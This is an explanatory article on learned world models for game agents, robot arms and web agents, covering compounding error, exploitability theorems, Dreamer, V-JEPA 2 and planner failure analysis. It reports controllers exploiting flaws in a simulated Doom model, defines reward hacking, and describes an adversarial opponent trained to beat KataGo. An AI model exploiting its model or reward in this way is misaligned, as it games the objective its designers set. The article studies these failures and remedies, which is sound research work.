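At a temperature of 0.10, the simulation nearly always follows the most likely prediction, and the monsters never fire whatever the player does. Almost any controller then gets a perfect score, so the controller learns nothing about dodging. It didn't have to search for this modelling error. At 1.15, fireballs move unpredictably and the player sometimes dies for no visible reason. Tricks that depend on an exact sequence of predicted frames rarely work, but dodging still does. At 1.30, the simulation is so hard that the controller learns less, though its results in the real game vary much less between attempts.

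Anyone who chose a controller by its score in the model would have picked the one that did worst in the game. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the controllers in Doom, so the real game had some influence on the result. Randomness also mattered in a small re-implementation by cybertronai, where the controller did well in the real environment when the simulation included noise and failed there when it didn't.

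### How small errors grow

A world model can also make large errors when no controller is exploiting its weaknesses. In a rollout, each predicted state becomes the input for the next prediction, so an early error affects every later prediction, a problem researchers call compounding error.

The model's worst-case error over many steps depends on two numbers. The first is *e*, the largest error the model makes in a single step from a correct starting state. The second is a growth factor, *L*. Taking the same action in two different states leads to next states that are at most *L* times as far apart as the original two.

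After one step, the prediction is wrong by at most *e*. The second step starts from that wrong state, so the old error can grow to *Le*, and the model adds a new error of up to *e*. Every later step again multiplies the existing error by *L* and adds *e*. After *H* steps, the total can reach

**e(1 + L + L² + … + Lᴴ⁻¹) = e(Lᴴ − 1) ÷ (L − 1)**

When *L* is exactly 1, the sum on the left is simply *e* times *H*.

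For example, a model might predict a fireball's position on the screen with an error of up to 1 pixel per step. If the growth factor *L* is 1.1, the error after 10 steps can reach (1.1¹⁰ − 1) ÷ 0.1, or about 16 pixels. The table gives the maximum error for other horizons and values of *L*.

| Steps ahead | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 pixels | 10 pixels | 16 pixels |
| 20 | 8.8 pixels | 20 pixels | 57 pixels |
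| 50 | 9.9 pixels | 50 pixels | 1,164 pixels |

With a growth factor below 1, old errors fade and the total error never exceeds 10 pixels. This might happen when a ball rolls into a bowl, since the ball ends up at the bottom wherever it started. With a factor above 1, the limit on the total error soon becomes too large to be useful.

Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, proved a version of this limit that also covers random events, and showed that the error can reach this limit when the model is deterministic and linear. In their version, *L* can be the growth factor of the real environment or of the model, whichever is smaller. Engineers can therefore limit the error by training a model in which small differences stay small. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) lists this remedy but points to a trade-off. A very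 smooth model cannot reproduce an event that depends on a small difference, such as whether a ball clips the edge of a table or just misses it.

The formula also explains why a model can do well in ordinary tests, which usually measure the error of a single step, and still be poor for planning. *Predictive but Not Plannable* (2026) argues from the same derivation that training a model on one-step predictions controls its usefulness for planning only indirectly, because the training reduces *e* but does not constrain *L*.

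### When the model prefers the worse policy

A prediction error leads to a bad choice only if it changes which option looks best. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) therefore defines exploitation by how a model ranks policies rather than by how accurately it predicts. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and its value is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. A model is exploitable if, for at least one pair of policies, it predicts a higher value for the policy that is worse in reality.

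The paper proves that such reversals are essentially unavoidable when an agent can choose from a rich set of policies, meaning one that includes every small adjustment to at least one policy. For example, an agent might turn left at each of two junctions with some probability, where raising either probability by one percentage point actually gains it 1 point. The model predicts this gain correctly for the second junction but predicts a gain of 2 points for the first. It is still correct that each increase helps. But if the agent raises the first probability by 2 percentage points and lowers the second by 3, the model predicts a gain of 4 − 3 = 1 point, while the agent actually loses 1 point (2 − 3 = −1).

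A combination like this exists whenever the model gets the relative worth of two adjustments wrong. A model avoids this only if it gets the relative worth of all adjustments right for every policy in the set. The proof shows that a model that does this in even a small region must rank all policies correctly everywhere. Every other model has a reversal, unless the choice of policy makes no difference to the reward.

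The theorem still applies even if the agent considers only policies close to the best one, or only policies that almost always take the same action in the same state. A model may happen to rank a short list of fixed policies correctly, but the paper finds no general condition that guarantees an imperfect model will produce no reversals.

The same theorem covers agents with an accurate transition model but a slightly wrong reward. Such agents can engage in *reward hacking*, earning a high score in a way their designers did not want. Any case of model exploitation can be rewritten as reward hacking, but the reverse is not true, because a reward can be wrong in tasks where the transition model has no effect on the ranking.

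### How far ahead a model is safe

A reversal may be too small to matter, and the theorem does not show that an agent will find it. The paper therefore also asks how far ahead an agent can plan before a reversal could exceed some tolerated size, ε. In a reversal of that size, the real environment favours one policy by more than ε and the model favours the other by more than ε. The answer depends on the model error, δ, which is the largest difference between the true and predicted probabilities of any outcome of any single action. With rewards between 0 and 1 per step, the safe horizon is

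**H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε ÷ δ)] ÷ 2**

For a tolerated reversal of 1 and a model error of 0.01, the square root is √400, or 20, and *H* is (2 + 20) ÷ 2 = 11 steps. For an error of 0.0001, the square root is 200 and *H* is 101 steps. Reducing the error by a factor of 100 therefore lets the agent plan only about nine times as far ahead.

These figures are effective horizons, which measure how much weight the agent gives to the future. They do not limit the length of a rollout. At an effective horizon of 11, each reward counts for 10/11 as much as the same reward one step earlier, so the weights add up to 11. A reward 11 steps away still counts for about 35% of its full value.

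The formula is tight, so nobody can prove a longer safe horizon from the same information. The paper shows this with a small example. An agent earns 1 point per step while it stays in a certain state. One action keeps it there, and the other has a 1% chance each time of moving it to a state where it never earns points again. The model swaps the effects of the two actions. At an effective horizon of 11, always taking the safe action is worth 11 points and always taking the risky one is worth 10. The model predicts the opposite, so the worse policy scores exactly 1 point higher in the model.

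A tolerance of 1 also becomes stricter as the horizon grows. It is about 9% of the most an agent can earn at an effective horizon of 11, but only 1% at 101.

The result assumes a finite number of states and actions, an agent that can see the full current state, and a model whose rewards are correct. Doom only partly meets the second condition, because one frame does not show the full state of the game. The formula also requires δ, the model's largest error for any action in any state, which an engineer could measure only by trying every action in every state. If the model is completely wrong about one action in one state, δ is 1 however accurate the model is elsewhere, and the safe horizon for a tolerance of 1 falls to 2 steps.

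A worst-case limit also does not predict what will happen in a particular task. The paper compares the limit with the actual reversals in some three-state examples with an effective horizon of 10. In one, the model error was 0.81 and the limit on reversals was 8.79, but the largest actual reversal was 0.66. In another, the model error was lower, at 0.64, but the largest reversal was 4.35. The formula can therefore be used to show that a model is safe over a short horizon, but exceeding that horizon is weak evidence of danger. Which errors the model makes, and whether training leads the agent towards them, matter more.

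### Shorter rollouts

Stopping each rollout early can limit compounding error. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) credits Janner and colleagues (2019) with a method that replaces a few long rollouts with many short ones, each starting from a state the agent has actually visited. In the fireball example with a growth factor of 1.1, a single 50-step rollout could be off by 1,164 pixels. Ten 5-step rollouts provide as much simulated experience, and each is off by at most about 6 pixels.

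A short rollout leaves out whatever happens after it ends, so the agent has to add a value estimate for the final state. That estimate can be out of date or wrong, as can the memories of drivers who simulate only the first part of a route and recall the rest. Starting rollouts from recorded states also gives the agent little practice in situations it has never reached.

The best rollout length depends on the starting state. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) proposes estimating how quickly the model's error builds up from each state, so that rollouts can run further where the model is reliable. This estimate must also be learned from limited data, and it may be wrong in the same unfamiliar states as the model.

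A model can also predict several steps at once instead of feeding each prediction into the next. The 2026 survey *World Models* describes a model that produces a sequence of states and rewards in a single pass. This model improved performance by 44% over one-step models on a standard set of simulated walking and running tasks.

### Disagreement and pessimism

Short rollouts limit the damage from a model's errors but do not show where the errors are. To find them, engineers can train several models on the same data, each from a different random starting point. The models' predictions tend to agree in situations that are common in the data and differ in rare ones, where the models had few examples to learn from, so disagreement suggests that the predictions may be unreliable.

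A pessimistic planner lowers a plan's score when its models disagree about the outcome. For example, five models might predict rewards of 12, 11, 12, 13 and 2 for crossing a narrow ledge, and all five might predict 8 for the longer way round. The ledge has the higher average, at 10. If the planner subtracts one standard deviation, about 4, the ledge scores 6 and the agent takes the longer way. A method called MOReL is stricter. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, its model treats any highly uncertain step as leading to a state the agent cannot escape.

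Training and running five models takes roughly five times as much computing as one, so a planner with a deadline has to consider fewer candidates or look less far ahead. Models trained on the same data can also make the same mistake. If the training data never shows the ledge giving way, all five may predict that it is safe. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) argues that a model fails when its stated confidence does not match how often, or by how much, its predictions are wrong, and that uncertainty itself is not a failure.

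Pessimism also makes an agent avoid good options that are unfamiliar. If the ledge is really worth 12, the cautious agent gives up 4 points each time and never finds out. Other methods do the opposite and send the agent to uncertain places to collect data. This makes sense in a computer game, where a fall does no damage, but it makes much less sense for a robot, or for an agent that has to learn from a fixed set of recordings and cannot collect more.

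### Predicting only what affects the score

A world model can waste much of its capacity on details that don't matter to the task. The image encoder in the 2018 agent was trained without any indication of which details were important. It reproduced the brick patterns on Doom's walls, but in the racing game it failed to reproduce road tiles that mattered to the task. *Towards Safe World Models* treats accurate prediction and usefulness for decisions as separate properties, since a planner can choose the wrong action even when the usual measures of prediction look acceptable.

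MuZero, a program that the AI company DeepMind described in *Nature* in 2020, searches through future moves using a learned model of the game. It converts the current position into a list of numbers, which does not have to reproduce the board or the screen, and predicts how the list will change after each possible action. From each list, it predicts the reward, the value of the position and the most promising next moves. Training compares these predictions with the rewards it later received and with the results of its own searches. MuZero matched DeepMind's earlier program AlphaZero at chess and the Japanese game shogi, and slightly surpassed it at Go, although AlphaZero had the exact rules for its search. It also set a new record across 57 Atari video games.

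Rewards give the model little to learn from, especially when they come rarely. According to the survey *World Models*, a later program called EfficientZero also trains its model by comparing each predicted list of numbers with the list that the program produces from the frame that actually followed. A model built around one reward is also harder to reuse for another task. A model that ignores the colour of doors because colour has never affected the score will be little help in finding the red one.

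People also find it harder to inspect a prediction that is not a picture. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* argues that reconstructing exact images is a good way to find out what information a compressed model has lost, though it should not be the final goal.

### Exact rules are not enough

A Go program that searches with the exact rules has a transition model with no errors, so it can compute the exact board position after any sequence of moves. It still cannot search to the end of most games, so it relies on a learned value estimate for the positions where it stops, and that estimate can be wrong.

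In March 2016, DeepMind's AlphaGo lost one of its five games against the champion Lee Sedol. Lee played a move the program had rated very unlikely, and for several moves afterwards AlphaGo still rated its own position as good. In research first published in 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. The opponent won more than 97% of games against a version of KataGo that searched deeply enough to play better than any human. It usually lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, which KataGo rated as safe until it was too late to save. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

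The opponent exploited an error in the value estimate, much as the Doom controller exploited errors in predicted frames. Searching further ahead helps only if the search reaches the capture.

### Strong agents from imperfect models

The most successful line of agents trained in learned models is Dreamer, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019. Dreamer plays for a while, updates its world model with what happened, practises in short rollouts that start from recorded situations, and then plays again. This helps correct exploitation, because an agent that has learned a trick that works only in the model will try it in the real game, fail, and add the failure to the model's training data. Ha and Schmidhuber had recommended such a cycle for tasks too complicated to learn from random play.

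*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) reports that the third version of Dreamer outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks without any change to its settings. One task was to find a diamond in Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and build a series of tools. According to heise online's *Study*, Dreamer did this without human examples or special training for the game. It needed about nine days of continuous play to find its first diamond, while an expert human takes 20 to 30 minutes (Scientific American, 2025).

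Later agents have learned faster. In *Improving Transformer World Models for Data-Efficient RL*, Dedieu, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) tested an agent on Craftax-classic, a simpler survival game. After a million steps, it earned 69.7% of the possible reward, compared with 53.2% for DreamerV3 and 65.0% for human players. Dreamer-CDP, a variant of Dreamer, predicts abstract states instead of images. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) reports that it matches the original Dreamer on a similar game, whereas earlier attempts to avoid predicting images had performed worse.

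The fourth Dreamer is a harder test of the world model, because the agent could not try anything in the real game during training. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained a world model on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, taught an agent to imitate the players, and then let it improve by practising in the model. They tested the agent in 1,000 one-hour games, in Minecraft worlds it had never seen. It made a stone pickaxe in more than 90% of games and an iron one in 29%, and it found diamonds in 0.7%. An agent built on Google's Gemma 3, a model trained on a far wider range of images and text, made an iron pickaxe in 11%. Practising in the model made Dreamer more successful than imitation alone, especially with the harder items.

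The researchers tested the model itself by having a person attempt 16 tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat, inside it and inside earlier models of Minecraft. The speed-ups in the table are relative to the real game, which runs at 20 frames a second.

| Model | Frames per second | Speed-up | Memory | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lucid-v1 | 44 | 2.2 | 1.0 s | 0 of 16 |
| Oasis (small) | 20 | 1.0 | 1.6 s | 0 of 16 |
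| Oasis (large) | about 5 | 0.25 | 1.6 s | 5 of 16 |
| Dreamer 4 | 21 | 1.05 | 9.6 s | 14 of 16 |

In the large Oasis model, a whole building would soon appear after a player placed only a few blocks. An agent practising there could wrongly learn that walls complete themselves. Dreamer 4's model makes fewer such mistakes but still has obvious faults. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or turn into other items. The model's memory also covers only the last 9.6 seconds, so it can lose information about anything that has been out of the player's view for longer.

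Several features of the training probably kept these faults from ruining the agent. Every practice rollout started from a recorded situation. The model also trained with slightly corrupted versions of earlier frames, which made it better able to handle errors in its own predictions. Hafner and colleagues trained its predictions on a representative sample of play rather than mainly on successful clips, because a model trained mostly on successes predicts success too often. They also penalised the agent for departing too far from the human players' behaviour. This keeps the agent close to situations covered by the model's training, but also makes it less likely to discover a strategy that no recorded player had tried.

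The speed-up of 1.05 applies to one simulated game on one graphics processor. This speed-up is enough for practice, which has no deadline and can run on many processors for as long as the budget allows. The corridor robot needed a far higher speed-up because it had only half a second to choose.

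## Robot arms that plan with learned visual models

A robot arm with a learned world model can predict what its camera would show after each possible movement, then make the movement that should bring the scene closest to a picture of the goal. Meta's V-JEPA 2 did this in 2025 on arms in two labs that its training data did not include. The system picked up a cup and moved it to the right place in 80% of trials, but took 16 seconds to choose each small movement. By late 2026, the fastest planners of this kind needed about a hundredth of a second, though only in simulated tasks. They can still fail if the search misses a good movement or the model wrongly predicts that a bad one will work.

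### Planning towards a picture

The planner starts with two images, the current camera view and a picture of the goal. An encoder, a neural network trained on images or video, turns each into a set of numbers that describes the scene. The planner then works as follows:

1. It draws a large batch of random action sequences.
2. For each sequence, the world model predicts the numbers that would describe the scene afterwards.
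3. The planner measures how far each prediction is from the description of the goal and keeps the few closest sequences.
4. It draws a new batch around the average of those sequences, and repeats steps 2 and 3 several times.
5. The arm carries out the first action of the final average. The camera takes a new image, and the planner starts again.

Engineers call the sampling in steps 1 to 4 the cross-entropy method. Suppose the gripper should move 8 centimetres to the right, and the first batch contains moves of −6, −1, 3, 7 and 12 centimetres. The planner keeps the two closest, 7 and 12, which average 9.5. The next batch, drawn more tightly around 9.5, contains 7.5, 8.5, 9, 11 and 12.5. The closest two are now 7.5 and 8.5, which average 8.

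*V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes two stages of training. The encoder first learned from more than a million hours of internet video by predicting descriptions of hidden parts of each clip. This taught it how scenes tend to change, but not what a robot's actions do. A second network, with about 300 million parameters, then learned from less than 62 hours of video of a Franka arm, a common research robot. This network received four frames a second and a record of how the gripper's position, angle and opening changed between frames. The videos included failed attempts, and the researchers did not label the tasks or which attempts had succeeded. For part of the training, the network predicted a second step from its own first prediction, which reduces compounding error.

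V-JEPA 2 describes each image with about 360,000 numbers, more than the roughly 197,000 colour values in the image itself, although researchers often call such descriptions compressed. The advantage of these descriptions is that the model does not have to reproduce every visible detail.

### V-JEPA 2 on two robot arms

The researchers compared V-JEPA 2 with Octo, a model that imitates recorded robot movements. They had trained Octo further on the same collection of robot videos. Each robot had a single low-resolution camera. The table gives the average success rate across the two labs, with ten trials of each task per lab.

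| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up and place a box | 65% | 10% |

These figures are rough because there were so few trials. For example, V-JEPA 2 succeeded more often at picking up and placing the cup than at grasping it in a separate test, even though placing the cup requires grasping it first.

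The planner also had help with the longer tasks. For picking and placing, people gave it three goal images of the object, first in the gripper, then near its destination, then in place. The planner worked towards the first for 4 actions, the second for 10 and the third for 4. It looked only one action ahead each time, which was enough because the next goal was always close. Without the intermediate images, it would have had to look much further.

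The model was also sensitive to the camera's position. It had to infer from the image which way the arm would move for a given command, often without seeing the robot's base. When the researchers moved the camera around the table, the directions the model inferred rotated with it. They tried several camera positions by hand before finding one that worked well. Across the positions they measured, the inferred movements were off by about 1.6 centimetres, while the real movements were about 5 centimetres long.

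Replanning made up for much of this. In the reaching tests, the arm got closer with every action and always ended within 4 centimetres of the target, even though the rotation made each action less direct. The researchers suggest that a robot could first make some random movements, measure the rotation and correct for it, but they did not test this.

### Which planners run faster than real time

V-JEPA 2 tested 800 candidate actions in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 for every action the arm took. One action lasts a quarter of a second in the training videos, so the planner simulated 2,000 seconds of movement in 16 seconds, 125 times faster than real time. The arm spent most of its time standing still because it waited 16 seconds for each movement. To choose each movement within a quarter of a second, the planner would have had to run 8,000 times faster than real time.

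The researchers also tried planning with Cosmos, a model that generates video. It took 4 minutes per action with a tenth as many candidates, so an 18-action task took over an hour. If its actions also last a quarter of a second, Cosmos simulated them at about 0.8 times real-time speed, even before allowing for the need to compare candidates. With Cosmos, the arm reached the target position in 80% of trials but never picked up and placed an object.

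*Fast-JEPA* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reduced planning time to an average of 10.88 milliseconds on four simulated tasks, such as pushing a T-shaped block and moving a cube with a robot arm. Each plan contains 25 actions, which together last 1 to 2.5 seconds depending on the task. The planner scores 129 such sequences for each plan, so it simulates actions roughly 12,000 to 30,000 times faster than real time.

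Three changes make this possible. The model represents an image with only 192 numbers. A learned network supplies an initial plan, so the search can start near a good answer. When the planner compares complete action sequences, it predicts only the final state of each one. Predicting every intermediate state nearly doubled the planning time, to 20.5 milliseconds, and barely changed the success rate.

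The next table compares planning time with the length of the movement. The first two rows come from real arms and the last three from Zhang and colleagues' simulated tasks, which used a different graphics processor, so this is not a controlled comparison. LeWM searches for actions with a step-by-step model, while INTACT chooses them without searching.

| System | Time to plan | Movement planned | Faster than the movement? |
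|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos | 4 minutes | 0.25 s | No |
| V-JEPA 2 | 16 s | 0.25 s | No |
| LeWM | 0.73 s | 1–2.5 s | Yes |
| INTACT | 0.026 s | 1–2.5 s | Yes |
| Fast-JEPA | 0.011 s | 1–2.5 s | Yes |

A robot can plan a movement in less time than the movement takes and still miss a deadline. Zhang and colleagues also set deadlines that included both planning and moving. In one task, a two-jointed arm had 1.2 seconds to reach a target. LeWM took about 0.76 seconds to plan, which left less than half a second for a movement that could take a full second. It succeeded in 7% of trials, compared with 87% for Fast-JEPA. Over all four tasks, the success rates were 12% for LeWM, 75% for INTACT and 88% for Fast-JEPA.

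Fast-JEPA carries out all 25 actions before it processes a new image, so for up to 2.5 seconds it cannot correct a mistake. It plans quickly enough to replan much more often. Another test imposed delays of up to 0.8 seconds between the image and the response while the target or surroundings changed. In two of the four tasks, success fell sharply as the delay grew.

Models built for real manipulation tasks tend to be slower. *WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) reports that its model takes 1.65 seconds to plan 15 steps ahead with a batch of four rollouts, so each step would have to last more than 0.11 seconds for planning to run faster than real time. An earlier model, Ctrl-World, took 29.4 seconds for the predictions alone.

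*Intercepting the Future* (2026) describes AHEAD, a system that uses a short prediction to make up for delay in an existing robot controller. AHEAD takes about 158 milliseconds to produce an action, and its world model predicts 100 to 167 milliseconds ahead, so the controller can respond to where a moving object will be. The prediction takes about 40 milliseconds, which is faster than real time.

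### Did the search or the score fail?

A planner may pick a bad movement because it never tried a good one, or because it tried a good one but scored it below a bad one. In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) told these failures apart using tasks for which they already knew a successful action sequence. After each failure, they scored that sequence with the planner's own model and compared the result with the scores of the candidates the planner had tried.

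A case counted as a search failure if the known solution scored better than every candidate, because the planner would have chosen that solution if it had found it. It counted as a scoring failure if some candidate scored at least as well as the known solution. For example, suppose lower scores are better and the planner's best candidate scored 0.33. A known solution that scored 0.09 would indicate a search failure, and one that scored 0.58 would indicate a scoring failure.

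The table gives results for two simple simulated tasks, pushing a block and crossing a room through a door, and for two simulators with robot arms. DINO-WM and JEPA-WM are world models that plan towards a goal image, much as V-JEPA 2 does.

| Task and model | Failures | Search failures | Scoring failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block pushing, DINO-WM | 34 | 29 | 5 |
| Block pushing, JEPA-WM | 28 | 23 | 5 |
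| Door, DINO-WM | 25 | 19 | 6 |
| Metaworld arm tasks, DINO-WM | 67 | 0 | 67 |
| RoboCasa kitchen, V-JEPA 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The kitchen result is weak evidence about handling objects, because most of those tasks only required the hand to reach a position, and a robot that stood still would have passed 69 of the 90.

In Metaworld, the planner's scoring rule worked well on real images, so its failures came mainly from the model's wrong predictions. Given the real final image, the rule ranked a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 94% of the time. This fell to 54%, barely better than chance, when it scored the model's prediction of that image.

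More search can make model exploitation worse, and Jia and colleagues give an approximate formula for the effect. If *N* candidates are about equally good in reality, and the errors in their scores are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the winning candidate looks better than it is by about

**σ × √(2 ln N)**

That is about 4.3σ with 9,000 candidates and 4.6σ with 36,000. A real planner's candidates are not independent, because each batch depends on the one before, so the researchers tested the prediction directly by making the search four times larger. In block pushing, DINO-WM's successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96. In Metaworld, the larger search found plans with better predicted scores in 108 of 112 tasks, but its successes fell from 45 to 43. JEPA-WM's successes in Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, though chance could explain the difference.

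Recorded demonstrations helped in both situations. In block pushing, starting the search from similar recorded movements raised DINO-WM's successes to 80, while carrying out the average of the 30 most similar movements produced only 44. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, that average succeeded 127 times without using the model, while using a world model to choose among the same 30 movements succeeded at most 87 times. This comparison somewhat favours the average, because the method for finding similar movements used the hand's goal position, and most of the advantage came from placing the hand correctly. Without the goal position, the average succeeded only 13 times.

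Rounding the numbers inside DINO-WM's predictor to 4 bits made the model worse. With everything else kept the same, the share of block-pushing failures that came from scoring rose from 22% to 91%. This is good evidence that the type of failure depends on the model's accuracy and not just on the task.

Labeling a failure as a search failure does not guarantee that a larger search will succeed, and the method needs a known solution for every task. Engineers could also have chosen the better way of using demonstrations without the labels, by comparing success rates. The labels are more useful for explaining why a remedy works than for choosing one.

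### Errors that change the decision

If wrong predictions cause so many failures, engineers need to know which errors matter. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) tested this in *Not All Errors Matter*, using a small grid world where an agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state, but only six of them, such as the positions of the agent and the key, affect the task. The other six include details such as the position of a distracting object.

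The researchers built 48 models that predicted correctly except for random noise, which they added in different amounts to the two groups of numbers. They also trained seven more models on data. All the models used the same kind of planner, which tried every sequence of moves up to a fixed depth, usually four moves.

Total prediction error correlated only weakly with success (−0.25), while error in the six relevant numbers alone had a much stronger correlation (−0.84). Two of the models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152, but the one with noise in the irrelevant numbers reached the goal 97% of the time, and the one with most of its noise in the relevant numbers reached it only 37% of the time. Errors in the relevant numbers did more harm when the search was deeper.

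An error can also start to matter when the task changes. In a second task, a previously irrelevant colour showed which of two goals was safe. A model with noisy predictions of that colour succeeded 97% of the time in the first task but only 82% in the second.

A model can have a small average error and still make a serious mistake, even when the average includes only relevant numbers. One model learned from random moves, which rarely led to picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it did not learn that the agent would be carrying the key after picking it up. Every simulated route through the door therefore looked blocked, and the agent never reached the goal. Another model, trained only on the relevant numbers, had the lowest error on them of any learned model but succeeded only 4% of the time. Neither error measure reliably ranked the seven learned models by success rate.

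Wang and colleagues designed the world, so they knew which numbers mattered. Their attempt to estimate relevance from data failed, and they did not test models that predict images. Their planner ignored irrelevant predictions, but a planner that measures the distance to a goal image usually cannot, because a wrongly predicted shadow can change that distance. This error can change which candidate the planner chooses, but only if it shifts some candidates' scores more than others.

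A result from a humanoid robot also suggests that better predictions are not always more useful. In *ω-0* (2026), one version of the robot's model performed real tasks better than another, even though it was worse at reconstructing future scenes. It used a different encoder for the current image, which probably gave it more useful information for choosing actions.

### Planning subgoals first

People chose the intermediate goal images for V-JEPA 2. Zhou, Wu and colleagues built a system called ID-WM that chooses its own (*Hierarchical World Models with Implicit Dynamics*, 2026).

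ID-WM has two models. The high-level model takes the current state and a set of random numbers and generates a state that the robot could reach within 25 time steps. Different random numbers lead to different reachable states. The planner searches for five sets of random numbers that produce a chain of subgoals ending near the goal. The low-level model, an ordinary world model, then works out the actions needed to reach each subgoal in turn. After trying all five subgoals, the planner observes the new state and makes another chain if necessary.

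This limits compounding error because the high-level model makes only five predictions in a row to cover up to 125 time steps, and the low-level model starts from a fresh observation after each subgoal. The planner can still exploit the high-level model by choosing extreme random numbers that produce impossible jumps, so ID-WM penalizes numbers far from zero.

In six simulated tests of navigation and block pushing, ID-WM succeeded 96% of the time on average, compared with 41% for a planner with a single world model. Almost all of the gain came from block pushing, since the single model already succeeded 97% of the time in a maze and 88% of the time in a room divided by a wall.

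The planners received exact positions in those tests, but a harder version of block pushing used camera images. The table compares ID-WM with DINO-WM, which plans at a single level, and with the planner from *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models*, which predicts the results of longer sequences of actions.

| Distance to the goal | Single level | Longer stretches of action | ID-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
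| 25 steps | 84% | 96% | 90% |
| 50 steps | 16% | 46% | 60% |
| 75 steps | 0% | 14% | 50% |
| Random start and goal | 0% | 2% | 26% |

Subgoals help with distant goals, but ID-WM still failed in about three-quarters of the trials with random starts and goals. Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that ID-WM takes longer to choose actions than a policy that responds directly, because generating each possible subgoal requires extra computation.

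### Models that predict video and actions together

The planners described so far give a world model an action and receive a prediction. A *world action model* instead predicts both the future and the actions that lead to it. Given a camera image and an instruction such as "fold the towel", it might generate a short video of the towel being folded, together with the matching arm movements. One example in *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026) is DreamZero, which builds on a model already trained to generate video.

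Most of these models predict one future and carry out the actions that go with it, without comparing candidate actions. If the prediction is wrong, the model has no alternative until it observes the scene again.

Some versions compare candidate actions. According to *Physical AI* (2026), Cosmos Policy predicts actions, future images and the value of the outcome, and can use these predictions to evaluate several candidates before acting. The τ0 world model can either produce actions directly or simulate candidate actions separately.

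Other versions skip the imagined future when the robot acts. *Fast-WAM* (2026) describes a model that learns to predict video during training but outputs actions directly from the current image and instruction. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (2026) summarises the Fast-WAM results as showing that removing the video training reduced performance more than removing the imagined future did. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from what the model learns by predicting, as it did for the Doom controller that practised in a world model and then played without rollouts.

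Leaving out the imagined future saves time. *One from Infinity* (2026) reports a delay of 39 milliseconds for a controller that does this. The controller outperformed the methods it was compared with on five real tasks with a humanoid and an industrial arm. In *GAWM* (2026), a small model still predicts the future, but only as abstract descriptions of the scene at two moments, which it then uses to produce one set of actions.

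*WA-JEPA* (2026) also keeps a single proposal but uses predictions to improve it. On a block-pushing task, this took 32 milliseconds, compared with 1,047 milliseconds for LeWM's search through a population of candidates.

The better a robot's first proposed plan, the less it loses by not comparing alternatives. In a direct test with Fast-JEPA, which is not a world action model, the proposed plans succeeded 93.8% of the time without comparison. Comparing alternatives raised this to 96.3% but doubled the planning time. Success rose by 5 percentage points in block pushing and did not change in the cube task, where the proposals already always succeeded.

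Comparing candidate movements can help only if at least one is good and the model can recognise it. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) therefore measures the two conditions separately for world action models. In the Metaworld results, at least one of the 30 recorded movements would have succeeded in 95% of the tasks, but DINO-WM chose a successful one in only 50%, compared with 45% for a random choice.

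A robot that compares actions also has a chance to reject a dangerous one, and its designers can add a new rule by changing how it scores actions. With a model that goes straight from image to action, they would usually have to retrain it or add a separate safety check.

### Wrong predictions, missing objectives and ignored uncertainty

A planner that compares actions can reject a dangerous one only if it predicts the danger and takes it into account. *Towards Safe World Models* distinguishes several ways a planner can fail to do this. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a kettle of hot water to the other side of a table where someone is sitting.

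The model might predict that the kettle will clear a cup that it then hits. A better model or more suitable training data could prevent this *prediction error*.

The model might instead correctly predict that the kettle will pass just above the person's hand, while the score measures only whether the kettle ends up in the right place. The survey calls this a *specification error* because the hazard is missing from the objective. A more accurate model would not help. Planners that score only the final image are particularly prone to this error, since a near miss along the way may not show in that image. Fast-JEPA does not predict the intermediate states of the plans it compares. A designer would need to have the model predict the path as well and add a penalty for passing too close to a person, like the corridor robot's.

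The model might also correctly estimate a 10% chance that the kettle will spill, while the planner uses only the most likely outcome. The survey treats this *ignored uncertainty* as a fault in planning. Wrongly estimating the chance at 0.1% would instead be a fault in the model. V-JEPA 2 produces a single prediction without a probability, so its planner has no such estimate to use.

Any of these errors could lead to the same accident, so the accident alone would not reveal the cause. The survey recommends attributing a failure to the earliest stage at which safety-relevant information became wrong. If the training data contained no examples of a heavy kettle swinging in the gripper, the fault began in the data, even though it appeared later as a wrong prediction and a bad plan.

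Jia and colleagues' method could help investigators find that stage. They could test a movement known to be safe in the planner's model and compare its predicted outcome and score with those of the movement the robot chose. If the model had correctly predicted the near miss and the planner still ranked that movement higher, collecting more robot video would not fix the problem.

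## Language-model agents that predict the result of an action before taking it

An AI agent built on a language model can operate a web browser or office software, for example to order a cable or edit a spreadsheet. Before clicking, it can use a language model to describe what each possible click would do, then choose the one with the best predicted result. In one experiment, this raised the share of tasks completed on live websites from 26% to 37%. But the model often describes a plausible page that does not exist, and the agent may buy the wrong item before it sees the real page.

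### Actions that cannot be undone

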